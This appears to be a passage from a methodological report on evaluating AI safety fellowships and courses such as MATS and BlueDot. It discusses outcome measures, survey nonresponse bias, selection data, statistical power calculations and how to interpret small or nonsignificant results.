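The simplest measure is whether an applicant has a job in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, which evaluators can look up for both fellows and rejected applicants. The 18 months should start at the admission decision because rejected applicants have no graduation date. Whoever decides which jobs count as AI safety should not know who was a fellow, since some jobs are hard to classify and recognizing a name could bias the decision.

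Evaluators should not count participation in the program as employment. In 1995, tax records made it seem that Job Corps had raised employment by 22 percentage points, while earnings fell, because the government recorded the small allowance that centers paid students as wages. Counting a fellow who is still on a stipend or a funded extension at follow-up as employed would be the same mistake.

Time to first role captures the benefit of getting people into the field sooner, but averaging it over only the people who found a role is a mistake. Suppose 50 of 100 fellows and 50 of 100 people in a control group find a role after six months, and the fellowship gets another 20 fellows into the field after 15 months. The average wait is then 6 months for the control group and 8.6 months for fellows, so the fellowship seems to slow people down. Evaluators can instead count the months each person works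 in the field during the first two years, with zero for those who never do. If everyone stays once they start, fellows average 10.8 months and the control group 9. This measure requires start dates, which people often give online, though not always accurately.

Publications are public, so evaluators can count them for every applicant without a survey. Papers begun after the fellowship are better evidence of its lasting effect than papers from fellowship projects, which mainly show that the fellows attended. But publication counts miss people in policy or operations and researchers whose employers don't publish. If fellows are more likely to take such jobs, a successful fellowship could appear to reduce output.

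Blind expert ratings come closest to measuring whether someone does good research. Blinding means removing names, acknowledgments and any mention of the program, though raters in a small field may recognize a paper anyway. At least two people should rate each piece, to show how far they agree. The hardest part is getting comparable work from rejected applicants, many of whom won't have written anything. Rating only existing work would compare most of the fellows with only the most productive rejected applicants. A fellowship could pay both groups to do the same short research task, but skill at a short task is only a surrogate for a research career. An average rating can also hide the one fellow whose work turns out to matter most.

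The job measure is the easiest of the four to collect fairly. Nobody has yet shown how well any of them predicts a person's contribution to AI safety five or ten years later. A program could begin to find out by recording all four for one round of applicants, including those it rejected, and looking everyone up again at three and five years.

### What missing answers do to an estimate

Alumni usually have more reason than rejected applicants to answer a program's survey. Suppose a program selects fellows by lottery and later surveys 100 fellows and 100 rejected applicants. Among the fellows, 90 reply and 63 of them (70%) work in the field. Among the rejected applicants, 60 reply and 30 of them (50%) do. The apparent effect is 20 percentage points. But depending on how many nonrespondents work in the field, the full count could be from 63 to 73 for the fellows and from 30 to 70 for the rejected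 applicants, so the effect could be anywhere from −7 to +43 points.

These limits assume the worst about everyone who is missing, and the truth is probably nearer the middle. But even small differences in response rates between the groups can badly distort the estimate. In the four-year Job Corps survey, 81.5% of the program group and 77.4% of the control group replied, which most evaluators would be happy with. Schochet and colleagues had tax records for nearly everyone, so they could compare people who replied with those who didn't. Being offered a place raised 1998 earnings by $401 among people who replied and seemed to lower them by $499 among those who didn't, for an overall effect of $222. Using only the people who replied would have made the effect look almost twice as large.

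Standard checks would not have detected this. Respondents in the two groups had very similar backgrounds, and the earnings gap between the groups before the program was no different for respondents than for nonrespondents. Schochet and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the survey reached a somewhat better-off part of the program group than of the control group.

Searching public records is the best way for a fellowship to fill in missing outcomes. If the evaluator in the example searches for the 40 missing losers and finds current jobs for 30 of them, 10 in the field, the possible effect narrows to between 13 and 33 points. Evaluators should search for everyone in the same way, without using what staff know about alumni. They should record people they can't find as missing, because someone without an online profile may have left the field or may work for an employer that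 prefers its staff not to advertise where they work.

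## What have AI safety programs measured so far?

AI safety programs have mostly measured where their alumni work and how much those alumni think the program helped. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, reviewed the published results of 17 programs and found no comparisons between participants and people outside a program. Some programs have also studied how well they select applicants, but almost entirely with data on the people they admitted.

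### An audit of 17 programs

The 17 included MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp, which started in 2018 and is probably the oldest. Thomas-Walters used AI to find each program's claims about its results, then checked every figure against the program's own pages. The table shows how many had published each kind of evidence:

| | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A control group, comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
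| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

The audit covers only what programs make public, so a program with good private records would look the same as one with none. Jones's spot check of rejected BlueDot applicants is a small exception to the zero in the first row, but it produced no figures.

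No program seems to have published a fuller comparison since the audit. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps and was not among the 17, responded by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only to apply for funding. The assessment includes a survey response rate and a cost per outcome, but no comparison group. ML4Good says it aims to add one for its next cohort.

Some of the most impressive figures come with little explanation. LASR Labs, a research program, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it has published no report on its results. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles", but it does not define the term or explain how it arrived at the figure.

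Thomas-Walters also noticed that the better-funded programs tended to share less. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The assessors warned that participants who seemed to have entered the field because of the camp might have entered it anyway. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, thinks AI Safety Camp commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that richer programs had little reason to do the same. That may well explain the pattern, and if so, funders have not been asking for public evidence.

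### What MATS alumni report

MATS publishes more data on its outcomes than most AI safety programs. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) replied. It reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship.

The 78% probably refers to the 49 or so people who had published alignment research. It can't refer to all 72, because only 68% of them had published any. That makes about 38 people, or roughly a quarter of the 157 alumni in those programs. The true share could be higher, since the other 85 alumni's answers are unknown.

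The answers are also hard to interpret. "Possibly" could mean a 10% or a 50% chance. A fellow who would otherwise have written a different paper in a doctoral program could truthfully say that their paper would not have happened without the fellowship. In job training, as the previous section described, participants' opinions of a program were mostly a poor guide to its effect on them.

In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would have entered alignment research anyway. But people might also be willing to take part unpaid because they expect the program to make a big difference to their careers.

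MATS also asked the winter 2023–24 cohort what they might have done that winter instead. Independent alignment research without a mentor was mentioned by 24%, alignment research with a mentor by 13%, a technology job outside alignment by 21%, and classes by 13%. People could give several answers, so between 24% and 37% had alignment research as an alternative. This question is more informative than asking whether the program helped, but it covers only one winter, and many of those who didn't mention alignment research could have entered the field a year later.

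Some alumni made more specific claims. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland said that the research agenda at Timaeus, another safety organization, would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later. An evaluator could check these claims by asking the organizations' cofounders and first funders. If Hobbhahn is right, Apollo alone could matter more than a large change in the placement rate. A few survey respondents also reported bad experiences, including one who said that MATS had slowed their involvement in the field.

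A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 responses. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, so it treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Respondents said MATS had helped them with research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger resume (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Much of what alumni value therefore seems to be access to employers rather than training. The employment figures need checking because, in most cohorts, at least 90% of respondents appear to work at an AI safety organization and at least two-thirds at a leading AI company. Either the categories overlap heavily or there is an error in the data.

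### Faster careers and unpublished evaluations

Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as quickly as possible, even if many would have got there eventually. This is a reasonable goal, but testing whether MATS achieves it still requires a comparison with people who did not take part. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The dates when rejected applicants started working in AI safety would be better evidence than these guesses.

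Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds MATS, had done several detailed, unpublished investigations of the program's impact. These may be good, since Coefficient Giving employs many of the people who know the field best, and Kidd argues that judging a safety program requires expertise that ordinary evaluators lack. Others in the discussion objected that choosing the best available grant differs from estimating what a program changed. Until the investigations are published, outsiders can't tell whether they used a comparison group.

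### A conference and a rationality workshop

The closest thing to a controlled study comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others and overlaps with the AI safety community. In *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) studied a September 2023 conference in Australia, where they were on the organizing committee. They surveyed attendees just before the conference and again six months later, and asked the same questions of people who had not attended, many of them from the conference mailing list. The survey covered friends in the movement, events, donations, job applications and opinions about which causes matter most. Both rounds were completed by 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees.

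On 19 of the 20 numerical measures, the two groups' changes over the six months did not differ significantly. The exception was donations, which rose by A$43 among attendees and fell by A$1,263 among the others. Fodor and Tidmarsh think this happened because some people give once a year, just before the Australian tax year ends in June, so their gifts showed up only in the first survey. Without the likely annual donors, the difference shrinks to A$341 and is no longer significant.

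The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. A calculator Willem Sleegers built for it suggests that, with groups of this size, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the survey's rating scales. With about 200 people in each group, the chance would have been 80%.

The groups also differed from the start. Attendees had 12.9 friends in the movement on average, compared with 4.9 for the others, and had been to nearly twice as many events. If very engaged people usually drift away and the conference kept them involved, attendees would show no change, and the study would not detect the benefit. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports these conferences, also said they expect most of the value to come from a few people who change jobs or start projects, which an average over 38 people could easily obscure.

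Fodor and Tidmarsh found little sign of the broad changes in motivation and behavior they had expected, whereas attendees usually report sizable benefits when organizers ask them directly. The study took about A$4,000 and 100 hours of work, which most AI safety programs could manage.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning and productivity techniques at four-day workshops. In 2012 it ran a trial that assigned some places at random, and it surveyed both those who got places and those who didn't again about a year later. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* reports that the people who got places became more emotionally stable and more confident that they could solve problems. Keys cautions that the trial was small and measured many outcomes, so some gains could be false positives. CFAR had considered the trial too small to be informative and still had not published the full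 results in 2015, though by then its staff thought that not publishing them had been a mistake.

CFAR's next study was larger but had no control group, because staff did not want to make people who were keen to attend wait a year. Of 196 people who filled in a survey before a workshop in 2014 or 2015, 135 filled in another about a year later. As in the earlier study, confidence and emotional stability had risen, this time by 0.16 and 0.13 standard deviations. People also felt less stuck in life, by 0.31 standard deviations. Income and working hours had not changed.

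Some of the gains may be recovery from a low point, like the rise in trainees' earnings after Ashenfelter's dip. Keys asked five staff members whether participants tend to arrive at a high or low point in their lives, and their answers averaged close to neutral, which is weak evidence either way. The two largest gains, of 0.45 and 0.41, were in planning projects well and in finding emotions helpful. The workshop teaches both, so participants may just have learned which answers sound good.

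In the same study, the first 10% of people to answer the survey had improved by 1.29 standard deviations on a combined measure, compared with about 0.4 for everyone else. CFAR later followed up with people from two workshops until 88% had replied, and the average gain in that group was the same as in the full sample. Missing replies therefore probably did not distort the final results much, but a program that closed its survey after a few days could badly overstate its success.

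Nobody seems to have published a randomized trial of an introductory AI safety course.

### How MATS and BlueDot choose people

The most detailed selection data come from an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions. It uses internal records from five cohorts and makes recommendations for the next round, so MATS staff or someone working for them presumably wrote it. In summer 2026, 1,991 of 2,203 applicants passed a first screen, and 804 reached the last stage, where mentors reviewed them and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of those 189 and put the other 63 on a waitlist.

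The composite score decided which applicants in the largest track reached the mentors. The analysis tests how well it separates the applicants whom mentors ranked from those they didn't. According to MATS, a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

This figure says very little about the quality of the score, because the cutoff alone could produce it. In the largest track, 954 people passed the first screen but did not reach the mentors, and another 491 reached them but went unranked. Suppose the score kept out all 954, and mentors then picked at random. A ranked applicant would outscore all of the 954 and, on average, half of the 491:

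$$\frac{954 + 0.5 \times 491}{954 + 491} \approx 0.83.$$

Among people who reached the mentors, a ranked applicant had a higher score than an unranked one 68% of the time. This is better evidence that the score contains some information, but it reflects whom mentors chose, not who went on to do good work.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares application data with fellows' performance, as rated by their mentors, in three earlier cohorts of 57, 67 and 55 fellows. The mentors rated skills, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. Education, a coding test and other application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in these ratings, respectively. The analysis summarizes this as less than 25%, which is true of only one cohort.

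Even these percentages probably overstate how well the same data would predict new fellows' ratings, because a regression on a small sample fits some noise. The regressions for the last two cohorts used seven to nine features. With 55 people, that many meaningless features would explain 13% to 17% of the variance by chance on average.

BlueDot found a similar lack of precision on its March 2024 alignment course. Jones compared participants whose applications had earned a "strong yes" with the other participants:

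| | "Strong yes" | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by their discussion facilitator | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), and three independent tests have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. Jones suggests that the strongest applicants were keener but also busier, and that some saw no need for a course project because they did similar work in their jobs.

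Jones also reports that people rated "neutral" made up 20% of strong participants but 25% of all participants, and takes this as a sign that the ratings have some predictive power. But Jones counted everyone rated "strong yes" as a strong participant, whatever they did on the course. That definition would lower the "neutral" share of strong participants even if the ratings predicted nothing.

### Why data on fellows can make a good score look useless

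Application scores may still be informative despite these results. Mentors rate only the people who got in, and those people have similar scores because the program selected them for high ones. Statisticians call this restriction of range. A score might easily distinguish a promising applicant from a hopeless one and still be of little help in ranking 60 promising ones.

Suppose a score explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in performance across all applicants. Scale performance so that its total variance is 1. The score then accounts for $R^2$ of it, and everything else accounts for $1 - R^2$. If the program admits people on the score alone, the variance of the score among fellows shrinks to a fraction $v$ of what it was, while the variance from everything else stays the same. Among fellows, the score therefore explains

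$$\frac{R^2 v}{R^2 v + 1 - R^2}.$$

If scores follow a bell curve and a program admits the top 5.7%, the share of applicants who got MATS offers in summer 2026, then the variance of scores among those admitted is about 0.14 times the variance among all applicants ($v$ ≈ 0.14). A score that explains 36% of the variance in performance among all applicants would then explain only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.64) ≈ 7% among fellows. That is close to the 8% in the first of the three MATS cohorts, but it does not show that the MATS data would predict performance that well among all applicants, because a nearly worthless score would also explain very little among fellows. Telling the two apart would require data on how applicants with low scores perform.

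The problem gets worse when a program weighs several qualities at once. In three cohorts, MATS found that a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings of those who did. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. But applicants who get in despite a weak coding score usually have another strength, such as an excellent research record. That strength can offset their weak coding, so test scores may show little relation to ratings among fellows even if coding ability matters a great deal across all applicants. The test may still be a poor one, but ratings of fellows alone can't show whether it is.

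Thomas-Walters cites another check on early judgments, in which a senior researcher later re-rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale. The average rating barely changed, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, and one of the two strongest performers had first seemed "below average". This is also weak evidence about applicants in general, because people already working in the field are a selected group too.

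Selection bias could still be large even if applications are only weakly linked to mentors' ratings. The ratings measure how well fellows did during the program, whereas selection bias depends on who would have entered the field without it. An applicant's contacts may be a much better predictor of that than research talent. MATS found that a reference from an AI safety organization was more strongly associated with selection than any other kind of reference. Applicants with such references already know someone in the field, and many might have found a job there without a fellowship.

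## How many applicants would a study need?

A lottery study would need about 385 people in each group to show reliably that a fellowship raises the share of people who enter the field from 50% to 60%. Most AI safety programs would take years to reach that number. A study of one cohort, with 60 fellows and 60 controls, would usually detect an effect only if it were at least about 26 percentage points. Small studies can still improve decisions, as long as nobody treats a failure to find an effect as proof that there is none.

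### The smallest effect a study would usually find

In *Minimum Detectable Effects*, Bloom (1995) proposed describing a study's power by its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that it has a good chance (usually 80%) of detecting. Detecting an effect means getting a result that is significant at the 5% level, which a program that did nothing would produce only 5% of the time.

Suppose each group has $n$ people and the outcome has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The gap between the two groups' averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. If evaluators could repeat the study many times, their estimates would form a bell curve around the true effect, with that standard error as its spread. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would therefore produce a significant result only half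 the time. To raise that to 80%, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. Adding the two gives

$$\text{minimum detectable effect} = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

For a yes-or-no outcome such as working in the field, $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of people who would do so without the program. If half would, $\sigma$ is 0.5:

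| People in each group | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | The same, if half would enter anyway (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 60 | 0.51 | 26 |
| 120 | 0.36 | 18 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 13 |
| 500 | 0.18 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6 |

The percentage-point figures are slightly too high for the smallest groups, because a yes-or-no outcome varies less as the share of yeses moves away from half. With 60 applicants in each group, the exact figure is about 24 percentage points.

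To find the group size for a given effect, an evaluator can turn the formula around. If the program raises the share from $p_0$ to $p_1$, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes about 95 people per group, and detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number needed, so a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560. A study of an online course that raised the share from 50% to 53% would need about 4,350 people per group. BlueDot, with more than 10,000 alumni, may be the only AI safety program that could ever run such a study alone.

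Bloom argues that evaluators should often test only for a benefit, because a program needs changing or closing whether it has no effect or does harm. A one-sided test lowers the multiple of the standard error from 2.8 to 2.49, so the smallest effect detectable with 60 applicants in each group falls from 26 percentage points to 23. But the test cannot distinguish harm from no effect, and a fellowship that drives people out of the field is a more urgent problem than one that only wastes money.

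### Dropout and substitution

These figures assume that every winner attends and no loser finds similar training. If 80% of winners attend and 20% of losers find equally good training elsewhere, participation differs by only 60 percentage points, and a 20-point effect shrinks to a 12-point gap between the groups. The required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the difference in participation, as David McKenzie explains in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*. The study would therefore need 1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many people, or about 260 in each group instead of about 90.

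Power falls less if the people who would gain most are also the most likely to attend. In McKenzie's example, based on a financial education experiment, power falls from 99.7% to 64.7% when only half of those invited take part, but it would fall only to 90.4% if that half were exactly the people with the most to gain. Power falls more if the applicants who would gain most are the ones who train elsewhere if they aren't selected.

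Dropout is probably a bigger problem for online courses than for funded fellowships. Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to help animals through their work, ran randomized trials of a one-hour advising call and a nine-week online course. Of 68 people invited to a call, 62 had one. Of 161 invited to the course, 120 completed at least a tenth of it, but only 42 (26%) finished. If a course helps only those who finish, a trial with that completion rate needs about 15 times as many people as it would if everyone finished.

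### Why a cutoff takes more people than a lottery

Regression discontinuity, which looks for a jump in outcomes at an admission cutoff, needs a larger sample than a lottery. Everyone admitted under a cutoff has a higher score than everyone rejected, so the analysis has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of being a stronger applicant. The more closely admission follows the score, the harder it is to separate the two. A lottery avoids this problem because winning is unrelated to an applicant's score.

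If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and admission, a cutoff study needs $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many people as a lottery. Suppose the program admits the top half of applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, $\rho^2$ is about 0.64 and the cutoff study needs 2.75 times as many people. If the score is a simple ranking, $\rho^2$ is 0.75 and it needs 4 times as many.

The multiple seems to improve when a program admits few people. Schochet (2008), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*, gives 2.17 for a program that admits a quarter of applicants and 1.52 for one that admits a tenth. But those figures compare the cutoff study with a lottery that is just as lopsided, and lopsided lotteries are themselves inefficient. Multiplying the two penalties shows the full cost:

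| Share admitted | Cutoff, relative to a lottery with the same split | That lottery, relative to an even split | Cutoff, relative to an even lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.75 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| A quarter | 2.17 | 1.33 | 2.89 |
| A tenth | 1.52 | 2.78 | 4.22 |

Suppose a fellowship admitted 126 of 2,203 applicants by score alone, using the numbers from MATS's summer 2026 round. With a standard deviation of 0.5, as before, a cutoff study of all 2,203 could detect an effect as small as about 15 points. A lottery with 126 winners and 126 losers could detect one of about 18 points, only 3 points larger, while following up almost 2,000 fewer people.

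Even that gain depends on outcomes rising in a straight line from the weakest applicant to the strongest, and on the program helping everyone equally. Schochet expects these assumptions to understate the sample a cutoff study needs. According to a guide from MDRC, allowing a separate curve on each side of the cutoff raises the multiples for a program that admits half its applicants from 2.75 to about 5 for bell-curve scores, and from 4 to 9 for rankings. Discarding applicants far from the cutoff increases the required sample even more. In *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, Deke and Dragoset (2012) used data from four education studies and found that a cutoff design needs 9 to 17 times as many students or schools as a randomized trial. For a fellowship that raises entry from 40% to 60%, that would mean about 1,700 to 3,200 applicants instead of 190.

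Exceptions to the cutoff further increase the number of applicants needed. In the World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, McKenzie gives the example of a business grant that a lottery could evaluate with 264 firms. If crossing the cutoff raised the chance of getting the grant by only 60 percentage points, and the evaluator dropped firms far from the cutoff, a regression discontinuity study would need 6,568 firms.

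### When one fellow produces half the value

Counting how many people enter the field values them all equally, which program staff often dispute. Suppose instead that 59 of 60 fellows produce one unit of value each and the last produces 59 units, half the total. The average is about 2 units and the standard deviation is 7.4. By the formula above, a study with 60 people in each group could detect a difference of 3.8 units, so the fellowship would have to almost triple the value its fellows produce for the study to usually detect the effect.

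The formula is unreliable here because it assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which they don't when they depend this much on one person. But the chances can be calculated directly. Suppose every applicant has a 1 in 60 chance of being exceptional, regardless of the program. A group of 60 then has no exceptional person about 36% of the time, one about 37% of the time, and two or more the rest of the time. In about two-thirds of comparisons between two such groups, one would produce at least 49% more than the other by luck alone.

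If the fellowship doubled the chance of being exceptional, to 1 in 30, the total value would rise by about half. That would be an excellent result, but an evaluator would need about 1,370 people in each group, or 23 cohorts of 60, to detect it reliably.

Online advertisers have a similar problem, because a few customers account for much of the variation in sales. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* describes 25 advertising experiments with at least 500,000 people each. In most, the confidence interval for the return on advertising spending was wider than 100%, and even the narrowest was wider than 50%.

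One remedy is to limit how much any single person can count. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data* (2021) recommends using such limits aggressively in large trials at technology companies, accepting some bias in return for much less noise. If the evaluator of the invented fellowship capped each person at 5 units, the standard deviation would fall from 7.4 to 0.5, but the exceptional fellow's share of the total would also fall, from half to 8%. If the fellowship exists to find and help that person, the study would precisely measure something other than what the fellowship is for.

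### Are people near the cutoff the wrong ones to study?

Some program staff object that cutoff studies leave out the strongest fellows. A bootcamp might admit 15 people and expect the best three to achieve more than the other 12 combined. An evaluator can reply that those three would probably have entered the field anyway, so the program may make more difference to the person ranked fifteenth.

In the example, if the fellowship raises each ordinary fellow's chance of entering the field from 50% to 70%, the 59 of them add 59 × 0.2 = 11.8 units. If the exceptional fellow already had a 95% chance, raising it can add at most 59 × 0.05 ≈ 3 units. The evaluator is therefore right if the fellowship only affects who enters the field. But if it also made the exceptional fellow's work 20% more valuable, that would add up to another 11.8 units, as much as it adds through the other 59 combined.

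The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a fellowship changes what its best fellows do once they are in the field. A good mentor could plausibly have that effect, but nobody has measured it. A study of who gets a job could not settle this, even if it covered the whole cohort. A lottery that included the strongest applicants could settle it in principle, but with one exceptional person per cohort, it would take decades to enroll enough of them.

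The people near a cutoff also vary more than their scores suggest, because scores contain errors. MDRC gives an example with three types of candidate, whose true scores average 3 points below the cutoff, 5 points above it and 7 points above it. If the scores are noisy enough, the two stronger types can make up 30% of the people who land at the cutoff. The less precisely a program scores its applicants, the more widely a result at the cutoff applies. A program whose reviewers often disagree therefore can't easily argue that everyone near its cutoff is mediocre.

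### What makes a study more precise

**Baseline measures** reduce the number of people a study needs if they predict the outcome. If information from the application form explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in outcomes, the study needs only $1 - R^2$ times as many people. In education, last year's test scores might explain half of the variation or more, which can halve the sample. The reduction would probably be much smaller for fellowships. In the earlier example, past employment in AI safety had a correlation of at most 0.23 with later employment, so it would explain at most about 5% of the variation and cut the 385 people per group to 366. A set of measures that explained 25% would cut it to about 290.

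**Unequal groups** raise the minimum detectable effect surprisingly little. Bloom calculates that splitting a fixed number of people 60/40 instead of 50/50 raises it by 2%, and splitting them 70/30 raises it by 9%. In the trial of training under the Job Training Partnership Act, staff wanted to turn away as few people as possible, so the evaluators put two-thirds of applicants in the treatment group, which raised the minimum detectable effect by about 6%.

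A selective fellowship is in the opposite position, since it has few places and many applicants. The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the formula for groups of different sizes:

$$\text{minimum detectable effect} = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_C} + \frac{1}{N_T}},$$

where $N_T$ is the number of fellows and $N_C$ the number of controls. With 60 fellows, going from 60 controls to 120 lowers the detectable effect from 26 points to 22, and 240 controls lower it to 20. Even an unlimited number would lower it only to 18, the same as running two cohorts with 60 controls each. The extra controls also have to be good enough to admit, so to find 240 of them the fellowship might have to lower its standards.

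Pooling cohorts or programs is the most effective way to increase precision. Five cohorts with 60 fellows and 60 controls each could together detect an effect of about 11 points, as could ten programs with 30 fellows and 30 controls each. The programs would have to measure the same outcome at the same interval after the admission decision, and the analysis would have to compare each cohort's winners only with that cohort's losers. Otherwise, differences between programs or years could look like effects of admission.

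Pooling trials can reveal an effect that most of them miss individually. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase. Only five found a statistically significant effect, but all 24 together showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value because most of the trials looked like failures.

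The trials pooled there tested similar drugs for the same condition. AI safety programs vary much more. If one fellowship raises entry by 20 points and another by zero, a pooled estimate of 10 points describes neither. It would still help a funder who supports both, but neither director could use it to decide whether to change anything. Pooling one program's cohorts avoids this but takes years, during which the program and the job market may both change.

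### Making a decision without a significant result

A funder has to decide whether to renew a grant even if the evidence is weak. Bayesian methods suit this situation because they combine what the funder believed before the study with what the study found.

Suppose a funder's best guess is that a fellowship raises entry by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10 to express the uncertainty, and that the grant is worth renewing if the true effect is above 5 points. The funder then starts out 69% confident that it is. A trial with 60 people in each group estimates an effect of 15 points, with a standard error of 9. This result is not significant. The updated best guess is an average of the two figures, weighted by their precision:

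$$\frac{10/10^2 + 15/9^2}{1/10^2 + 1/9^2} \approx 12.8.$$

The uncertainty shrinks to 6.7 points, and the funder is now 88% confident that the effect is large enough. If the trial had estimated an effect of zero, that confidence would have fallen to 47%. Neither result would be statistically significant, but the funder might reasonably renew the grant after the first but not the second.

The weakness of this approach is that the answer depends on the starting guess. A skeptic who expected no effect, with a standard deviation of 5 points, would begin 16% confident that the grant was worthwhile and end 37% confident after seeing the same estimate of 15 points. The funder should write down the starting guess before seeing any results and show how the conclusion changes under other reasonable guesses. With a few hundred people in each group, the optimist and the skeptic would agree much more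 closely after seeing the results.

*Current sample size conventions* (Bacchetti, 2010) goes further and rejects the idea that a medical study with less than 80% power is inadequate. It points out that the usual calculations are unreliable and leave out a study's most important results, which are its estimates and confidence intervals. Alternatives include choosing a sample size by its cost, or by how much the information would improve a decision. This is a good argument for a small study of a fellowship that already has a list of applicants who lost its lottery, since looking up 120 careers takes little work. It is a weaker argument for starting a lottery that mentors dislike if the cohort is too small to change anyone's mind.

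### Failing to find an effect is not finding none

The invented fellowship raises entry from 50% to 70%, which is a large effect by the standards of job training. A trial with 60 people in each group would still fail to find a statistically significant effect 37% of the time. If the true effect were 10 percentage points, the trial would fail to find one 80% of the time. In those cases, a headline saying the fellowship "had no significant effect" would be accurate, but most readers would take it to mean that the fellowship does not work.

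Altman and Bland describe researchers who made this mistake in a medical trial. The researchers compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although they had calculated that they needed 1,800. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

To show that an effect is negligible, an evaluator can use an equivalence test. The evaluator chooses a range of effects too small to matter, ideally before the study, and checks whether the data rule out everything outside it. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, applied lenient versions of this test to the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in leading economics journals, and between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed. If an evaluator of a fellowship counted any effect within 5 points of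 zero as negligible, a trial would need about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing the test if the true effect were zero. Almost no AI safety program could therefore be shown to have a negligible effect, even if it had no effect at all.

In *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics*, Abadie (2020) argues that a non-significant result from a large dataset is often more informative than a significant one, because few economists expect an effect of exactly zero.

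Small studies also tend to overstate the effects they do find. With 60 people in each group and a true effect of 10 points, only estimates of about 18 points or more would be significant, and the significant positive estimates would average 23 points. *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, from the nonprofit network EGAP, gives the same warning about underpowered studies. If several fellowships each ran a small trial and only those with significant results published them, the published results would make fellowships look more than twice as effective as they are.

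An estimate can be statistically significant even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect, as MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains. The estimate needs to be only 1.96 standard errors from zero, while the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. For example, the trial of mentoring for women in economics had a standard error of 5.6 percentage points for holding a tenured or tenure-track job. That implies a minimum detectable effect of about 16 points, but the estimate of 11 points was just large enough to be significant.

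The trials by Animal Advocacy Careers show how hard it is to interpret results from groups of this size. Six months after applying, the share of people who said they had found a new role that could help animals was about 10 percentage points higher among those offered an advising call than in the control group. The organization took its overall results as tentative evidence that both the calls and the course worked. The research group Rethink Priorities reanalyzed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant. The trial of the calls had 134 applicants. Even if all of them had answered the follow-up survey, which many did not, the trial could have reliably detected only effects of at least 0.48 standard deviations. The reanalysis is therefore a reason to doubt the benefits, but it does not show that the calls failed.

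Evaluators can prevent some of this confusion by reporting the confidence interval first and, once the study is over, recalculating the minimum detectable effect from the standard error they actually obtained. A World Bank blog post describes a similar check that McKenzie and Chris Woodruff did on past trials of business training. They used each trial's actual sample and the variation in profits to work out what effect it could have detected. Most trials had little chance of detecting a 25% rise in profits, or even a 50% one.

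## Which designs could a small AI safety program use?

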